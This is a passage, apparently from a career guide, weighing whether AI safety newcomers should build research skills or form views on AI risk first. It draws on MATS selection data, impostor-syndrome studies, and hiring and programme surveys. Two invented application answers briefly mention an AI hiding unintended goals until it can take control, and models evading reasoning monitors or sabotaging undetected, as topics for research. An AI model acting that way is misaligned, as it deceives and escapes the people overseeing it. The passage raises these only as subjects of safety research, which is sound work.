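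The analysis recommends keeping the question because it screens applicants effectively and takes little effort, and the numbers give this some support. Streams listed about 188 people. If MATS had immediately rejected the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants, it would have had 449 fewer applications to consider and lost about 17 of the 188. Rejecting the lowest two fifths would have lost about 40, more than a fifth of the people mentors wanted.

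The data only weakly support the analysis's further claim that the score matters much less by the last stage, because most low scorers have already dropped out. Among the 791 empirical-track applicants who reached that stage, the figure was 61% instead of 65%, and the margins of error overlap.

A bigger problem is that the score predicts which applicants mentors want, and mentors may be wrong. In a wider review of its selection process, MATS (2026) found that a standard coding test predicted who got into three cohorts but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated those fellows. The same could be true of the risk ranking, which couldn't be checked this way because the summer 2026 cohort had no mentor ratings when the review appeared.

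The score also can't show whether an applicant has an inside view or is deferring to others. If the reference order ranks AI systems with the wrong goals above misuse by criminals, a newcomer who learned that order from a course last month gets full marks, while someone who has studied both for a year and reached the opposite conclusion loses points. An applicant who only wants a high score would do best to learn what people in the field usually say.

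Selecting for agreement can also make a field look more unanimous than it is. Suppose half of a programme's applicants hold the usual ranking and half an unusual one, and mentors choose from the two halves at the rates for MATS's highest and lowest fifths, respectively. About 80% of the people chosen would hold the usual ranking, although nobody had changed their mind. A newcomer who then deferred to the majority of fellows would be mistaking a result of selection for evidence about AI.

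### What applicants say they did

The autumn 2026 applicant had no machine learning experience to put on a CV but had three research papers, in mathematics and automated planning. They applied to nine streams and answered 14 questions, writing about 4,500 words in 20 to 25 hours. The most common theme of the questions was a research direction that interested them. They spent much of the time working out proposals, so applying made them think seriously about research, though not necessarily about risk.

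They regretted writing one essay on a popular topic and advise others to stand out by choosing something few applicants will mention. They also regretted writing about 1,000 words for a stream at Meta whose work didn't especially excite them, because it took time from applications they cared about. One of the nine streams, with OpenAI's safety team, accepted them after a 25-minute interview that mainly tested research taste.

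*My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, by an applicant to the summer 2024 programme, describes similar interviews. Twelve mentors invited the applicant to interview, and the conversations were mostly about research ideas on questions the mentors already planned to study. Interviewers also asked about career plans, but none asked why a particular stream interested the applicant. Some of the written questions were conceptual ones about alignment, but the applicant came to think that written answers mattered less than they had expected, and got an offer from a mentor whose questions they hadn't answered.

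The two applicants disagree about how much written answers matter, perhaps because their backgrounds were different. The 2024 applicant had worked on AI safety evaluations, and mentors were most interested in that. The 2026 applicant had no comparable experience and suspects that the essay was the main reason OpenAI offered an interview. If that is right, newcomers have the most to gain from a good answer about their ideas, but they are also the most tempted to sound surer than they are.

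Neither of them reports having to claim a belief they didn't hold. But both won places, so they may not have felt the pressure that others did, and people seldom publish accounts of pretending to agree. Ada's description of acting a more confident version of herself on an introductory course suggests such pretending happens, although she wasn't being selected for anything.

An application requires far less than the three months on threat models in Plan B. *Applying to MATS* (2026) describes an ideal applicant who knows the field about as well as someone who has finished a technical course from BlueDot, and encourages people who fall short of this to apply too. A 40-hour course, plus the 24 hours that the autumn 2026 applicant thinks reasonable for someone similar to spend on the application, takes about 3% of the newcomer's year. She can do that under either order. The main difference is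 that on the skills-first path, the timing depends on the deadline.

### Whether to filter harder

Some people at MATS want stricter selection. Chris Ackerman argues in a memo, mentioned in the analysis of the risk ranking, that MATS should filter more aggressively for commitment to its mission. A former fellow of two cohorts proposed a test taken without the internet or a language model, with questions such as why a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) might come to seek power. The fellow had met some participants who seemed not to have thought much about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, though most participants were very concerned about it.

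The argument for filtering is about what fellows do after the programme. A mentor can make sure a fellow's project is useful during the programme, but can't do much once the fellow leaves. Someone who joined for the career benefits may take what they learned to a job making AI systems more powerful. *Applying to MATS* already suggests that people who mainly want a line on their CV should reconsider applying.

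Opponents answer that a person can build excellent tools for alignment researchers without being convinced that AI threatens humanity, and that the field needs people more than ideas. They also think applicants could easily prepare for such a test. This last objection counts against using the questions to measure motivation, but it is weaker if the aim is only to make sure that everyone has come across the arguments, since people who memorise an argument have at least read it.

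Programmes also exist partly to help people form views, so a strict test could keep out people who would benefit. On MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* page, Thomas Larsen, a fellow in summer 2022, says he would otherwise have been studying infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty, because he liked the maths. He says he had no view of his own on which parts of alignment were important, and that MATS gave him a much deeper understanding of the problem. A test of threat models might have excluded him, though MATS chose this testimonial to advertise itself, so we can't infer from it how often this happens.

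### Two answers to the same question

Suppose a programme's form includes the question "Which risk does your project address, and how would it help?" Two invented applicants both want to work on monitors that read the reasoning a language model writes out before it acts. The first writes:

> The greatest risk from AI is that a system more capable than people will pursue goals its developers never intended, hide this until nobody can stop it, and then take control. Monitoring a model's written reasoning addresses this risk directly, because developers can catch a deceptive plan before the model carries it out. My project will make this monitoring more reliable and so reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

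The second writes:

> I want to measure how often a monitor misses sabotage. I can explain why a model might have goals its developers didn't intend. Training rewards behaviour, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour. I rely on other researchers for the claim that such a model could become capable enough to cause a catastrophe. I find this plausible but couldn't defend it against a well-informed critic. The weakest step in my argument is the assumption that future models will go on writing out their real reasoning. If they stop, my project will help much less.

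The first answer shows that the applicant knows the standard argument and can explain it clearly, but not whether she can defend every step or copied it from a course. She doesn't mention that a model's written reasoning might not reflect what it is really doing, and an assessor can't tell whether she missed the problem or left it out to sound confident.

The second answer shows the assessor what the applicant claims to understand and what she takes from others, as in Shlegeris's map of unproved steps. An interviewer can press her on the step she says she can defend. The assessor also learns what would make her drop the project, which is useful to a mentor supervising it. But the answer doesn't show that she can run the experiment, and a work sample would be better evidence of that.

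A reviewer scoring commitment might still prefer the first applicant. The second admits that she can't defend the claim that the whole case for the work depends on, and a reviewer with several hundred applications to read could take that as doubt about the mission. On a ranking question like the one MATS used, the two would probably get the same score, since both put unintended goals first. Applicants who don't know how reviewers will read such an admission have a reason to leave it out.

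Applicants can rehearse candour too, and will start adding uncertainty if they learn that reviewers like to see it. A language model can write either answer in seconds. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellowship applicants may not use a language model for any part of the application unless a particular form or test allows it, and may be disqualified if they do. Residency applicants may use one but must disclose it, because MATS says it is assessing their own reasoning and judgement.

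A follow-up question is harder to prepare for. In the autumn 2026 applicant's OpenAI interview, the interviewer brought up an answer from the written application, and the applicant, having prepared mostly for other things, was caught "a bit flat-footed". An interviewer could ask either of the invented applicants what she would do if models learned to keep their plans out of their written reasoning. The second applicant has already thought about that. If the first has too, she can show it within a minute or two.

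One of the Residency's questions directly rewards the second kind of answer. Applicants who want to start an organisation or a research programme must describe what they will test in their first 90 days and what evidence would lead them to revise, pause or stop the project. To answer well, they need to know which of their assumptions could be false, but they don't need to have settled how dangerous AI is.

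## Impostor feelings and what causes them

A newcomer who wins a fellowship by sounding surer than she is may later feel she doesn't deserve it. Psychologists have studied this feeling since the 1970s, mostly as a mistake that capable people make about themselves. But the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2023), in *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP*, argues that most people who feel like impostors are right. Reassurance suits a newcomer who underestimates herself, but if Wentworth is right, most newcomers who feel like impostors need to learn more instead.

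### Competent people who doubt themselves

In *The Imposter Phenomenon in High Achieving Women*, Clance and Imes (1978) described more than 150 successful women they had worked with in therapy, discussion groups and college classes. The women had doctorates, professional standing or excellent grades, but believed they were not intelligent and had fooled everyone who thought otherwise. Some students imagined that an admissions committee had let them into graduate school by mistake. One woman with two master's degrees, a PhD and many publications thought she wasn't qualified to teach remedial classes in her own field.

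In this clinical sense, the person is competent and other people have judged her correctly. Clance and Imes had no comparison group, and about a third of the women had come to them for therapy, so their paper can't show how common the feeling is. They thought it was rarer and milder in men, but later studies have had conflicting results.

Clance and Imes also tried to explain why success doesn't cure the feeling. A woman who fears exposure works extremely hard, does well, and credits her effort rather than her ability, so she is just as afraid before the next test. They found that repeated success was not enough to break this cycle.

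Other women's sense of phoniness was "based in part in reality", because they hid their own opinions and told professors and supervisors what they wanted to hear. A student might fill an exam answer with studies that supported her professor's bias, although she disagreed with it. She would get a good grade but never find out what grade her real opinion would have earned.

This part of the clinical account fits AI safety best. Ada, the data scientist who pretended to be more comfortable than she was in course discussions, couldn't take other people's approval as approval of her real self. An applicant who copies the standard argument about AI risk from a course has the same problem if she gets in.

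### How common the feelings are

Most researchers measure impostor feelings with a questionnaire that Clance developed. People rate its 20 statements about competence, praise and success on a scale of 1 to 5, so totals run from 20 to 100. Researchers commonly classify scores below 40 as no impostor feelings, 40–59 as mild, 60–79 as moderate and 80 or higher as severe. Someone who chooses the middle answer every time scores 60, which counts as moderate.

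*Prevalence, Predictors, and Treatment of Impostor Syndrome* (Bravata, Watts and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 62 studies with 14,161 participants. Estimates of the share of people with impostor syndrome ranged from 9% to 82%, largely because the studies used different questionnaires and cutoffs. In a Korean study of 654 Catholics, 24% had impostor syndrome with a cutoff of 62, and 39% with a cutoff of 58. A survey of 459 Austrian college students found intense feelings in 9% and at least moderate feelings in 86%, so the same survey can give a very low or very high rate depending on the cutoff. Some researchers split their sample at the median score, which labels about half of any group as impostors.

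The review also covers graduate students. Jöstl and colleagues surveyed 631 doctoral students in Austria in 2012 and found at least slight impostor feelings in 82% and clearer symptoms in 33%. Among 213 psychology graduate students in the United States, 80% had at least moderate feelings and 30% had significant ones. A newcomer doing a PhD can therefore expect many of the people around her to have some impostor feelings, and perhaps a third to have them strongly.

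There is less evidence about people in AI safety. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and AI, and discussed the results with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours in June 2026. About 60 to 110 people answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45 with less than ten years in their field. Impostor syndrome was the second most common problem on a list of psychological difficulties, with 60% saying they experienced it, after difficulty switching off from work, at 68%.

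These figures don't show that impostor feelings are more common in AI safety than in a university department. Respondents ticked an item on a list rather than filling in Clance's questionnaire, and people who find the work hard may have been more likely to answer. The survey also covered several fields, and the results don't separate newcomers from people who have worked for years.

A psychotherapist who treats AI safety workers suggests some causes in *Let's talk about Impostor syndrome in AI safety*. The field attracts very capable people and has more newcomers than it can absorb, so they compete with each other. Some had parents who gave approval only for impressive achievements. The therapist describes an illustrative client, Ezra, who has just started an AI governance fellowship. He keeps quiet in meetings, is afraid to ask his supervisor about an unfamiliar topic, and works 80 hours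 a week looking for the answers online. The therapist recommends that he keep a journal of what he has learned, because he can control his learning but not what his colleagues think. This is clinical opinion without data, but Ezra's case illustrates how impostor feelings can slow learning, since a supervisor could have answered many of his questions in minutes.

### Whether the feelings follow ability

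Most studies in the review that checked grades found no link between grades and impostor feelings, which suggests the feelings are not an accurate reading of ability. The only one that followed students over time surveyed 137 college students before and after a midterm exam. Those with high impostor scores expected to do worse and were more anxious, but their grades were not significantly different. Three other studies also found no link, and one found an association. Among 115 people in various occupations, those with higher impostor scores were less confident on a test but no less accurate.

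Experience doesn't reliably remove the feelings either. Bravata and colleagues found six studies that looked at age. Two found that older people had weaker impostor feelings, three found no effect, and one found a decline with age among professionals but not among students. In a study of 185 doctors training in family medicine, impostor scores were unrelated to years of training. *Exploring Factors Affecting Impostor Syndrome among Undergraduate Clinical Medical Students*, a survey of 228 students in Thailand, found no appreciable difference by grades or year of study.

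One result suggests that the feelings fade with experience. In *The prevalence of imposter syndrome among neurosurgeons in Europe*, 94% of 232 respondents had at least moderate signs. Among residents, who were still in training, 24 of 110 (22%) had intense signs, compared with 16 of 122 (13%) qualified neurosurgeons and fellows. This gap could easily be chance. Even if it is real, it may exist because the people with the worst self-doubt left before they qualified.

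Among the Austrian doctoral students, those who were also faculty members had stronger impostor feelings but more confidence in their ability to do research. A person can apparently become more confident that she can run a study while becoming less sure that she deserves her position. One possible reason is that people expect more of her once she has a title.

All of this fits the clinical idea fairly well, but grades and years of training are poor measures of what Wentworth has in mind. A student can get top marks in a machine learning course without being able to explain why a network failed to train.

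### People who notice a real gap

Wentworth gives Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, as an example of someone who knows what he is doing. Bengio doesn't know in advance what an experiment will show, but he has a model of which questions matter and what the obstacles are. Wentworth mentions a paper by Bengio and colleagues on recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step. The signal used to train such a network can grow out of control or fade to nothing as it passes back through the steps. Thinking about this problem leads naturally to the paper's design, which people trying ideas at random are unlikely to find.

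Wentworth contrasts Bengio with the median person in machine learning, who has installed some libraries, loaded a trained model, perhaps adjusted it a little, and doesn't deeply understand why things sometimes work. This person expects most projects with the same budget to be about equally valuable. Wentworth doesn't claim that Bengio's models are always right, but someone with a wrong model can still correct it and apply the correction elsewhere, much as a person in a dark room who suspects there is a wall can follow it and avoid hitting it again.

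He thinks people who feel like impostors have usually noticed something true. They may be no worse than their colleagues, because the median colleague doesn't understand the work either. He rejects the usual reassurance that nobody knows what they're doing, because some people understand far more than others, even though nobody's model is perfect. He says at the start of the essay that his account probably doesn't hold in every case.

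Wentworth's main complaint is that people have to pretend. The "LARP" in his title is live-action role-playing, in which players act out characters. People get a degree without learning why things work, and then everyone expects them to know. They benefit from pretending, since only the few who understand a field can tell who doesn't. Keeping up the pretense leaves them little chance to learn, which Wentworth considers the worst effect. He would rather they say openly that they are at an early stage and work on their understanding where it is worth the effort.

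### When people without models still make progress

Wentworth accepts that people without models can do a lot of good work. How much they contribute depends on three conditions:

- how hard it is to build a first general model of the field
- how many easy problems are left
- how good the feedback is, so that people can tell when a random attempt has worked

If good models are rare but feedback is good and easy problems are plentiful, many people trying things at random may produce most of the progress. This is much less likely if either the feedback or the easy problems are missing. Even with both, people who understand what they are doing will probably succeed more often and get further with each success.

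Wentworth's grandfather, an estate agent, did well for years until business slowed late in his career. When Wentworth asked him why customers chose him over other agents, he had never thought about it. He then realised that he had met many of them through town events and local politics, from which he had since withdrawn. He could tell from his success that his approach worked, but not which part of it mattered.

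Judging by these conditions, a newcomer doing Nanda's throwaway projects can make progress before she understands much, because the problems are easy and the results come quickly. She is unlikely to find good answers to the large questions about AI risk in the same way.

Wentworth advises people who feel like impostors to treat learning as their main job. They can mostly do this during ordinary work, by paying attention to what succeeds and investigating strange failures until they know exactly what went wrong. He also advises them to set some big goals, plan backwards from them, and occasionally check which of their work is leading toward those goals. He thinks they will probably have their own models after a few years.

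He calls these models "inside-view", but he mostly means an understanding of why things work in one's field, which is closer to research taste than to a threat model. A newcomer could follow nearly all of his advice while building skills first. Only his advice to plan backwards from big goals requires thinking early about what the work is for.

### What the claim about the median rests on

A commenter, TurnTrout, asked Wentworth what observations had led him to think that the median person in machine learning lacks deep models. Wentworth answered that it was "mostly a gestalt sense" from years of dealing with people in the field. He had looked at courses and syllabuses, read papers and blog posts, talked to people at places such as MATS, and seen their CVs. Someone who knows little linear algebra, for example, probably can't understand several of the common models of why training fails.

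Wentworth also explained how he recognises a model. Suppose a network is learning badly. One researcher thinks training is moving slowly along the floor of a long, narrow valley, where height represents error. She can measure how narrow the valley is, check whether updates bounce from side to side, or try a training method designed for such valleys. If she is right, these tests should all agree. Another researcher thinks training is stuck in a small dip, and he can do little except restart it somewhere else and see whether it does better. Wentworth says the first researcher has the richer model, even if she is wrong.

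This makes his claim clearer but doesn't test it. He relied on impressions, but he could have asked a sample of researchers why a particular training run failed and counted how many gave an explanation with checkable parts. Syllabuses list what people were taught, and they may have learned much more later. MATS trains people who are still entering the field.

Thomas Kwa, another commenter, was more sceptical. At ICML, a leading machine learning conference, he had seen many papers with deep models behind them, probably well over 5%. He suspected that researchers have models but sensibly trust experiments more. As an example, he compared two algorithms for training AI systems by trial and error, where the one with the weaker mathematical justification works better. Wentworth replied that 10–20% felt about right to him and that he had only meant the median. He thought Kwa's example missed the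 point, because someone who just fiddled with settings would probably have invented neither algorithm, since both depend on the insight that overly large updates were ruining the training.

Nathaniel Monson supported Wentworth's view, drawing on six months of meetings with a prominent professor's research group. The professor wanted to know whether the group could get a model to do something, and had little interest in why it happened. But Monson also considers him an exceptionally good researcher. If that is right, a person can lack the kind of mental model Wentworth describes without being an impostor in any ordinary sense.

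Even if Wentworth is right about the median researcher, impostor feelings may not track who lacks good models. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 researchers have good models, in line with his 10–20%. If half of each group feel like impostors, 425 of the 500 people with the feeling are right that they lack good models (85%), although the feeling is equally common in both groups. If the feeling is instead more common among those with good models, at 70% against 40%, 340 of the 445 people with the feeling are still right (about 76%). To show that people are noticing a gap, somebody would have to find that the feeling is more common among researchers without good models.

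### A standard almost nobody can meet

Newcomers to AI safety may also feel like impostors because they have been given an impossible task. They hear that serious researchers have independent views on whether AI is dangerous and what to do about it. They try to form such views in a few months, fail, and conclude that they don't belong. Nanda's dread of the subject as a student began similarly. This explanation rests on a few personal accounts, and nobody has measured how many newcomers it applies to.

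This claim resembles the reassurance that Wentworth rejects, but is different. Researchers can differ greatly in how well they understand their field even if none of them has worked out the whole case about AI risk without relying on others. A newcomer might be right that she lacks a good model of neural networks, but wrong to think that established researchers don't need to defer to others.

In the discussion of *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA*, one contributor wanted to reassure people who feel bad about having to defer so much. The contributor suggested they choose which questions to investigate based on how important each one is, how long it would take to get a more reliable answer, and how much a different answer would change what they do.

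Comparison with other people may also play a part. Louis Jaburi commented on Wentworth's essay that not knowing something doesn't bother him, but meeting people who know much more makes him feel like an impostor. Another commenter, Tao Lin, pointed out that when people in AI safety picture machine learning experts, they tend to think of researchers at companies such as OpenAI, most of whom he thought understand deep learning about as well as Bengio. If newcomers compare themselves with that group, joining a stronger team could make the feeling worse just as they start learning faster.

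### When each explanation expects the feelings to fade

| Explanation | The feelings should fade when | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Competent people misjudge themselves | They stop hiding and start to believe praise; more success isn't enough | Mostly no link with grades; no trials of treatment |
| Beginners lack skill | They gain experience | Mixed results for age and training |
| People lack models of why things work | They can explain their successes and failures | Wentworth's impressions |
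| Newcomers face an impossible standard | They can defer openly, even with no new skill | A few personal accounts |
| People compare themselves with stronger colleagues | The gap narrows or they change whom they compare themselves with | Remarks by commenters |

These explanations can all be true of the same person, and one person's relief can fit more than one of them. Nanda felt better after a researcher at OpenAI told him about having started without clear views himself. The conversation gave Nanda no new skill or understanding of AI risk, so his relief fits the impossible-standard explanation. It also fits the clinical account, because Clance and Imes recommended groups in which one woman admits the feeling and the others are relieved to find that they share it.

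The clinical account gives the least reason to expect that another year of study will help, whatever the newcomer studies. Under Wentworth's account, a year of study could help if she learns why her methods work, but not if she only collects certificates. If the standard is the problem, a mentor could help in the first week by telling her which questions the team leaves to others.

Making it easier to defer carries a risk, however, because a newcomer could stop feeling like an impostor and still have no model of her own. Another researcher may build excellent models and feel like a fraud throughout her career. Impostor feelings are therefore a poor guide to what a researcher should learn next. She would get a better idea by trying to explain why her last experiment failed, or by writing down which steps in the case for her work she takes on trust.

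## What training programmes and hiring surveys report

Employers and training programmes deal with hundreds of newcomers, so their records depend less on any one person's experience. But nobody collected these records to compare learning research skills first with forming views on AI risk first. MATS, a mentored fellowship, wanted to know whom to admit and how to train them, and ARENA, a bootcamp, wanted to know whether its course worked.

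### Whom safety teams wanted in 2024

In winter and spring 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, for 30 minutes to two hours each. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024) summarises the opinions they had in common, without naming the interviewees or reporting how many held each opinion. The interviews only partly supported the common claim that the field was mainly short of research leaders, which the project had set out to check.

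Jones and yams sorted researchers into three types. *Connectors* link theory to experiments and use their own models of the problem to choose what to work on. *Iterators* run experiments quickly and learn from the results. *Amplifiers* know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators. The examples include Buck Shlegeris as a connector and Neel Nanda as an iterator, which fits their advice. Shlegeris wants researchers to try to understand the whole argument for their work, while Nanda tells beginners to start running experiments. The types don't exactly match the division between leads and contributors, since Nanda is an iterator who leads a team.

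Most organisations wanted iterators. Safety teams at the big AI companies had more experiments waiting than people to run them. Organisations with fewer than ten staff had little use for another connector, because most existed to pursue one founder's ideas. Once they grew to about 20 staff, they badly needed amplifiers. Academics also mainly wanted iterators, though they valued connectors more than the companies did. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals on a few established directions to many speculative new ones.

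In the comments, one of the study's writers said that many interviewees had asked for about 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors. Only 2% or 3% of that mix would be connectors, although MATS was getting many applications from people who wanted to be one. One interviewee, asked by MATS whether another "big ideas" person would help, said the ideas would have to be really good, because many people's big ideas aren't.

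One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. Connectors often start organisations, and the study deliberately said little about founders. The number of vacancies therefore understates the value of a good connector, but is still a fair guide to how many jobs a beginner could apply for.

The study also describes how people become each type, and its path for iterators is close to skills-first advice. Iterators need technical ability, an interest in AI safety, a problem to work on and a community to support them, and can then become useful fairly quickly. At first they may work on something only because they have heard it is useful, but they become choosier with experience.

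Connectors take much longer. Interviewees repeatedly said that connectors need regular debate with many well-informed people, as well as study and experiments, to fully develop their conceptual skills. This supports Shah's claim that working on one topic doesn't give a researcher an overall view of AI risk. But forming views alone may be risky, because the interviewers thought connectors were more likely than iterators to get stuck on their early ideas.

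MATS decided to admit more iterators, partly because it expected experienced iterators to do well in connector roles too. If so, a newcomer who doesn't know which role will suit her loses little by starting with experiments. But MATS based this expectation on interviews, and did not follow a group of iterators to see how many became connectors.

### What had changed by late 2025

In MATS Research's late-2025 interviews, employers still preferred iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily work of running experiments. John Teichman, who conducted all the interviews, wrote in reply to a reader that companies were starting to look for a mix of connector and iterator, or at least for iterators with extremely good research taste.

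A newcomer who starts a year of preparation in late 2026 will finish around the time these employers expected the change. That is a reason to pay more attention to views than the 2024 study suggested, though not a strong one, because the 2024 interviewees also predicted what the field would need and their predictions were mixed.

Ryan Kidd, who managed the 2024 study, was more interested in amplifiers. About 18 months after it appeared, he told the podcast Into AI Safety that training them was the easiest gain for people trying to grow the field. In autumn 2026, MATS opened a track for people who want to found organisations or build up the field. This work depends more on management experience, so neither order of learning prepares people especially well for it.

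### Where programmes put the arguments about risk

Introductory courses cover the risks before the techniques. In the course described in *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, participants could start with an optional week on machine learning. They then spent a week each on AGI, how AI systems could get the wrong goals, and threat models. After that they studied techniques such as learning from human feedback, and they finished with a project. MIT's student group, MAIA, follows much the same order in *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group with no work outside the meetings.

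Bootcamps begin with engineering. The ARENA course of May and June 2026 opened with an optional week on neural networks, then spent a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning, evaluations and projects. Threat modelling came in the evaluations week, when participants had to decide which dangerous behaviour to test for. But ARENA takes only people who have already thought about AI risk. It selects applicants partly on how likely they are to work on safety rather than on AI in general, and eight of the 26 people who finished the course came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*, a two-week course in 2025 that used some of ARENA's material, also suited people who already knew the basics of AI safety, for instance from an introductory course.

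Until summer 2023, MATS had its fellows, then called scholars, take an alignment course before they started research. When MATS published a new reading list, it reported that alumni who reviewed that summer's research plans had found the scholars much better at describing a project than at explaining how it would reduce risk. In winter 2023–24, MATS replaced the course with seven weekly discussions, held during the scholars' research, on topics such as how AGI will arise and how hard alignment is. Staff expected most of the improvement to come from repeated practice with feedback, helped by the reading.

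Halfway through the research phase, every scholar had to submit a plan that named a threat model, a theory of change and a project. The median plan scored 76 out of 100, but the score covered the whole plan, so it doesn't show whether the new order made scholars better at explaining why their work mattered.

That winter Nanda ran his own training month, which began with interpretability techniques and ended with a two-week research sprint. It included an early discussion group on whether interpretability is useful at all. He admitted 30 people and kept ten, mainly based on their sprints.

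| Programme | What participants should already have | Where the arguments about risk come |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals | Little; an optional week covers machine learning | In the first three weeks, before techniques |
| MAIA, summer 2026 | Little; self-paced machine learning comes first | Before technical approaches and policy |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | Good Python, some involvement in AI safety | In the fourth of five weeks, with evaluations |
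| OAISI, 2025 | Linear algebra, Python, basic AI safety | Before the course |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | An alignment course, research experience | Alongside research, with a written threat model halfway through |

Someone who takes an introductory course, then a bootcamp, then a fellowship will read about risk for perhaps 40 hours, practise engineering for about five weeks, and then have to defend a threat model while doing research. Many people follow a path like this, which combines the skills-first and views-first approaches. Because many graduates of the engineering courses had already taken a course on risk, it is hard to compare the two approaches by comparing programmes.

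### What participants found useful

In winter 2023–24, 38% of MATS scholars called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme. The median scholar went to four of the seven strategy discussions and considered the discussions a small part of the programme's value. Just over half wanted fewer, and another 6% wanted many fewer. Four discussions of 60 to 90 minutes take four to six hours, or about 1% of a ten-week full-time programme, not counting the reading. For summer 2024, MATS cut the series to five weeks and chose a few core readings, because scholars had struggled to find the time.

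The 2024 hiring study similarly reports that scholars in earlier MATS intakes rated seminars and readings lower when they were compulsory than when they were optional. That doesn't show that people learn less from compulsory reading, since those who choose to attend a session usually expect to like it. Scholars may also judge a discussion by whether it helps with their current project, whereas a better understanding of threat models might matter most when they choose their next one.

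MATS also asked scholars how much they had improved on a ten-point scale, and they reported average gains of 1.93 points in breadth of knowledge, 1.53 in depth of technical skill, 1.35 in research taste and 1.25 in building a theory of change. The differences are small, and self-assessment is especially doubtful for theories of change. A scholar who finds a flaw in the argument for her project may rate herself lower even though she now understands the argument better.

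ARENA's participants mostly valued the technical teaching. All 26 answered its surveys, and when asked to name their most valuable gain, 18 mentioned machine learning skills and 12 mentioned personal connections. Nine chose interpretability as their favourite part of the course, but only one chose the evaluations week, which included threat modelling. They complained mainly that the exercises that week were less polished and gave less immediate feedback, which is hard to avoid when the task is to decide what could go wrong with an AI system.

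ARENA participants also estimated that learning the four weeks of material alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks on average, including 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations. If they are right, the bootcamp saves about 5.6 weeks, or 224 hours. A newcomer who gets a place could spend those hours on threat models and still have the same engineering skills as someone who studied alone for all 9.6 weeks. However, these estimates are guesses by people who enjoyed the course, and ARENA made offers to only 5% or 6% of its 571 applicants (its report gives both 30 and 35 as the number of offers).

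Some people might never finish ARENA's curriculum alone. TARA, a part-time training programme, teaches it with weekly Saturday sessions. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where* reports that 19 participants put their chance of completing the curriculum independently at 42% on average. One ARENA participant said the main benefit was structure and motivation rather than speed. A newcomer who has to study alone may therefore learn less engineering in a year than a timetable suggests, whether she starts with research skills or with views on AI risk.

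### What graduates went on to do

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were employed or interning in alignment or AI control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) worked on making AI more capable.

The share of all alumni working in alignment would be below 78% if people who had left the field were less likely to reply. It would be 36% if no non-respondents worked in alignment and 90% if all of them did. In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS gave a similar figure of about 80% working directly in AI safety or security, and said that its 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers.

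Much of this success probably comes from choosing people who would have done well anyway. MATS staff wrote in 2024 that selection accounted for much of it, because people usually need years to develop the skills and the research phase lasted only ten weeks. They found it more reliable to admit people who were already 90% of the way there. When MATS asked the winter 2023–24 scholars what they would have done otherwise, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said alignment research with one. Nobody followed similar applicants who missed out, so it is unclear from these records how many alumni owe their careers to the programme.

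ARENA's figures show the same problem more clearly. At the end of its 2026 course, six of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which ARENA credits to the course or its location. Eight more were applying, five planned to apply later, and one intended to work in a neighbouring field.

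In an unsigned analysis of a 2025 survey, MATS reports what alumni thought had helped them. Thirty-two mentioned better research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, although skill was the most common single answer. Better understanding of AI risk isn't on the list, perhaps because alumni didn't have that option or counted it as research skill.

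Mentors' ratings of fellows at MATS can't show whether knowledge of AI risk makes people better researchers, because they can't separate the contributions of skills and views. Mentors rate fellows on their skill in their specialty, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but MATS found that a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation in these ratings. A mentor who likes a fellow's experiments will tend to give her high marks for knowledge of AI safety too.

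Even perfect records of jobs and papers wouldn't show whether the research reduced risk. In Shah's example, Bob could publish his work on blurred photographs, get a job on a safety team and count as a success, although the work would be useless for alignment. That success would also depend on the judgement of a fairly small group. MATS describes a "chain of trust" in which it chooses advisers, advisers choose mentors, and mentors choose scholars, who often choose their own projects. If the advisers are wrong about which research matters, the programme could keep placing nearly everyone in safety jobs without anyone noticing the mistake.

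### Preparing to contribute or to lead

For contributors, the records mostly support moving quickly into supervised research. In 2025, employers told MATS Research that they had too few senior people to train juniors, so they looked for candidates who needed little supervision. They trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague they knew, more than interviews, credentials or publications. Once a newcomer has taken an introductory course and can code well, a month on a project with someone who can recommend her will probably help her more than another month on threat models.

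Some engineering jobs in AI safety are an exception. The leading companies usually choose their existing engineers for the roles that build safety methods into their products, and those roles require years of experience with large software systems. A newcomer who wants one may do better to take an ordinary engineering job first and keep up with the arguments about risk in her spare time.

People who want to lead research need to think about risk for longer, but the interviews suggest that they should do it with others. In the 2024 study, MATS chose to treat its programme as a residency for connectors and not judge them too heavily on their early output. A future lead might spend a few hours a week for several years arguing about threat models with other researchers, alongside her technical work. She also has to remain someone others can work with. Several growing organisations looking for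 managers said that research vision seemed to go with unwillingness to compromise. They preferred candidates with good people skills and some knowledge of AI safety over those with strong opinions on strategy.

A newcomer probably can't tell in her first year which role will suit her. Employers told MATS Research that even three months of full-time research is often too short to show who can work independently and who needs close supervision to do well.

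## Experiments on learning order and on research with AI agents

Testing the two orders directly would require randomly assigning newcomers to start with research skills or with views on AI risk, then comparing their work a few years later. None of the relevant career guides, surveys and studies reports such an experiment in AI safety.

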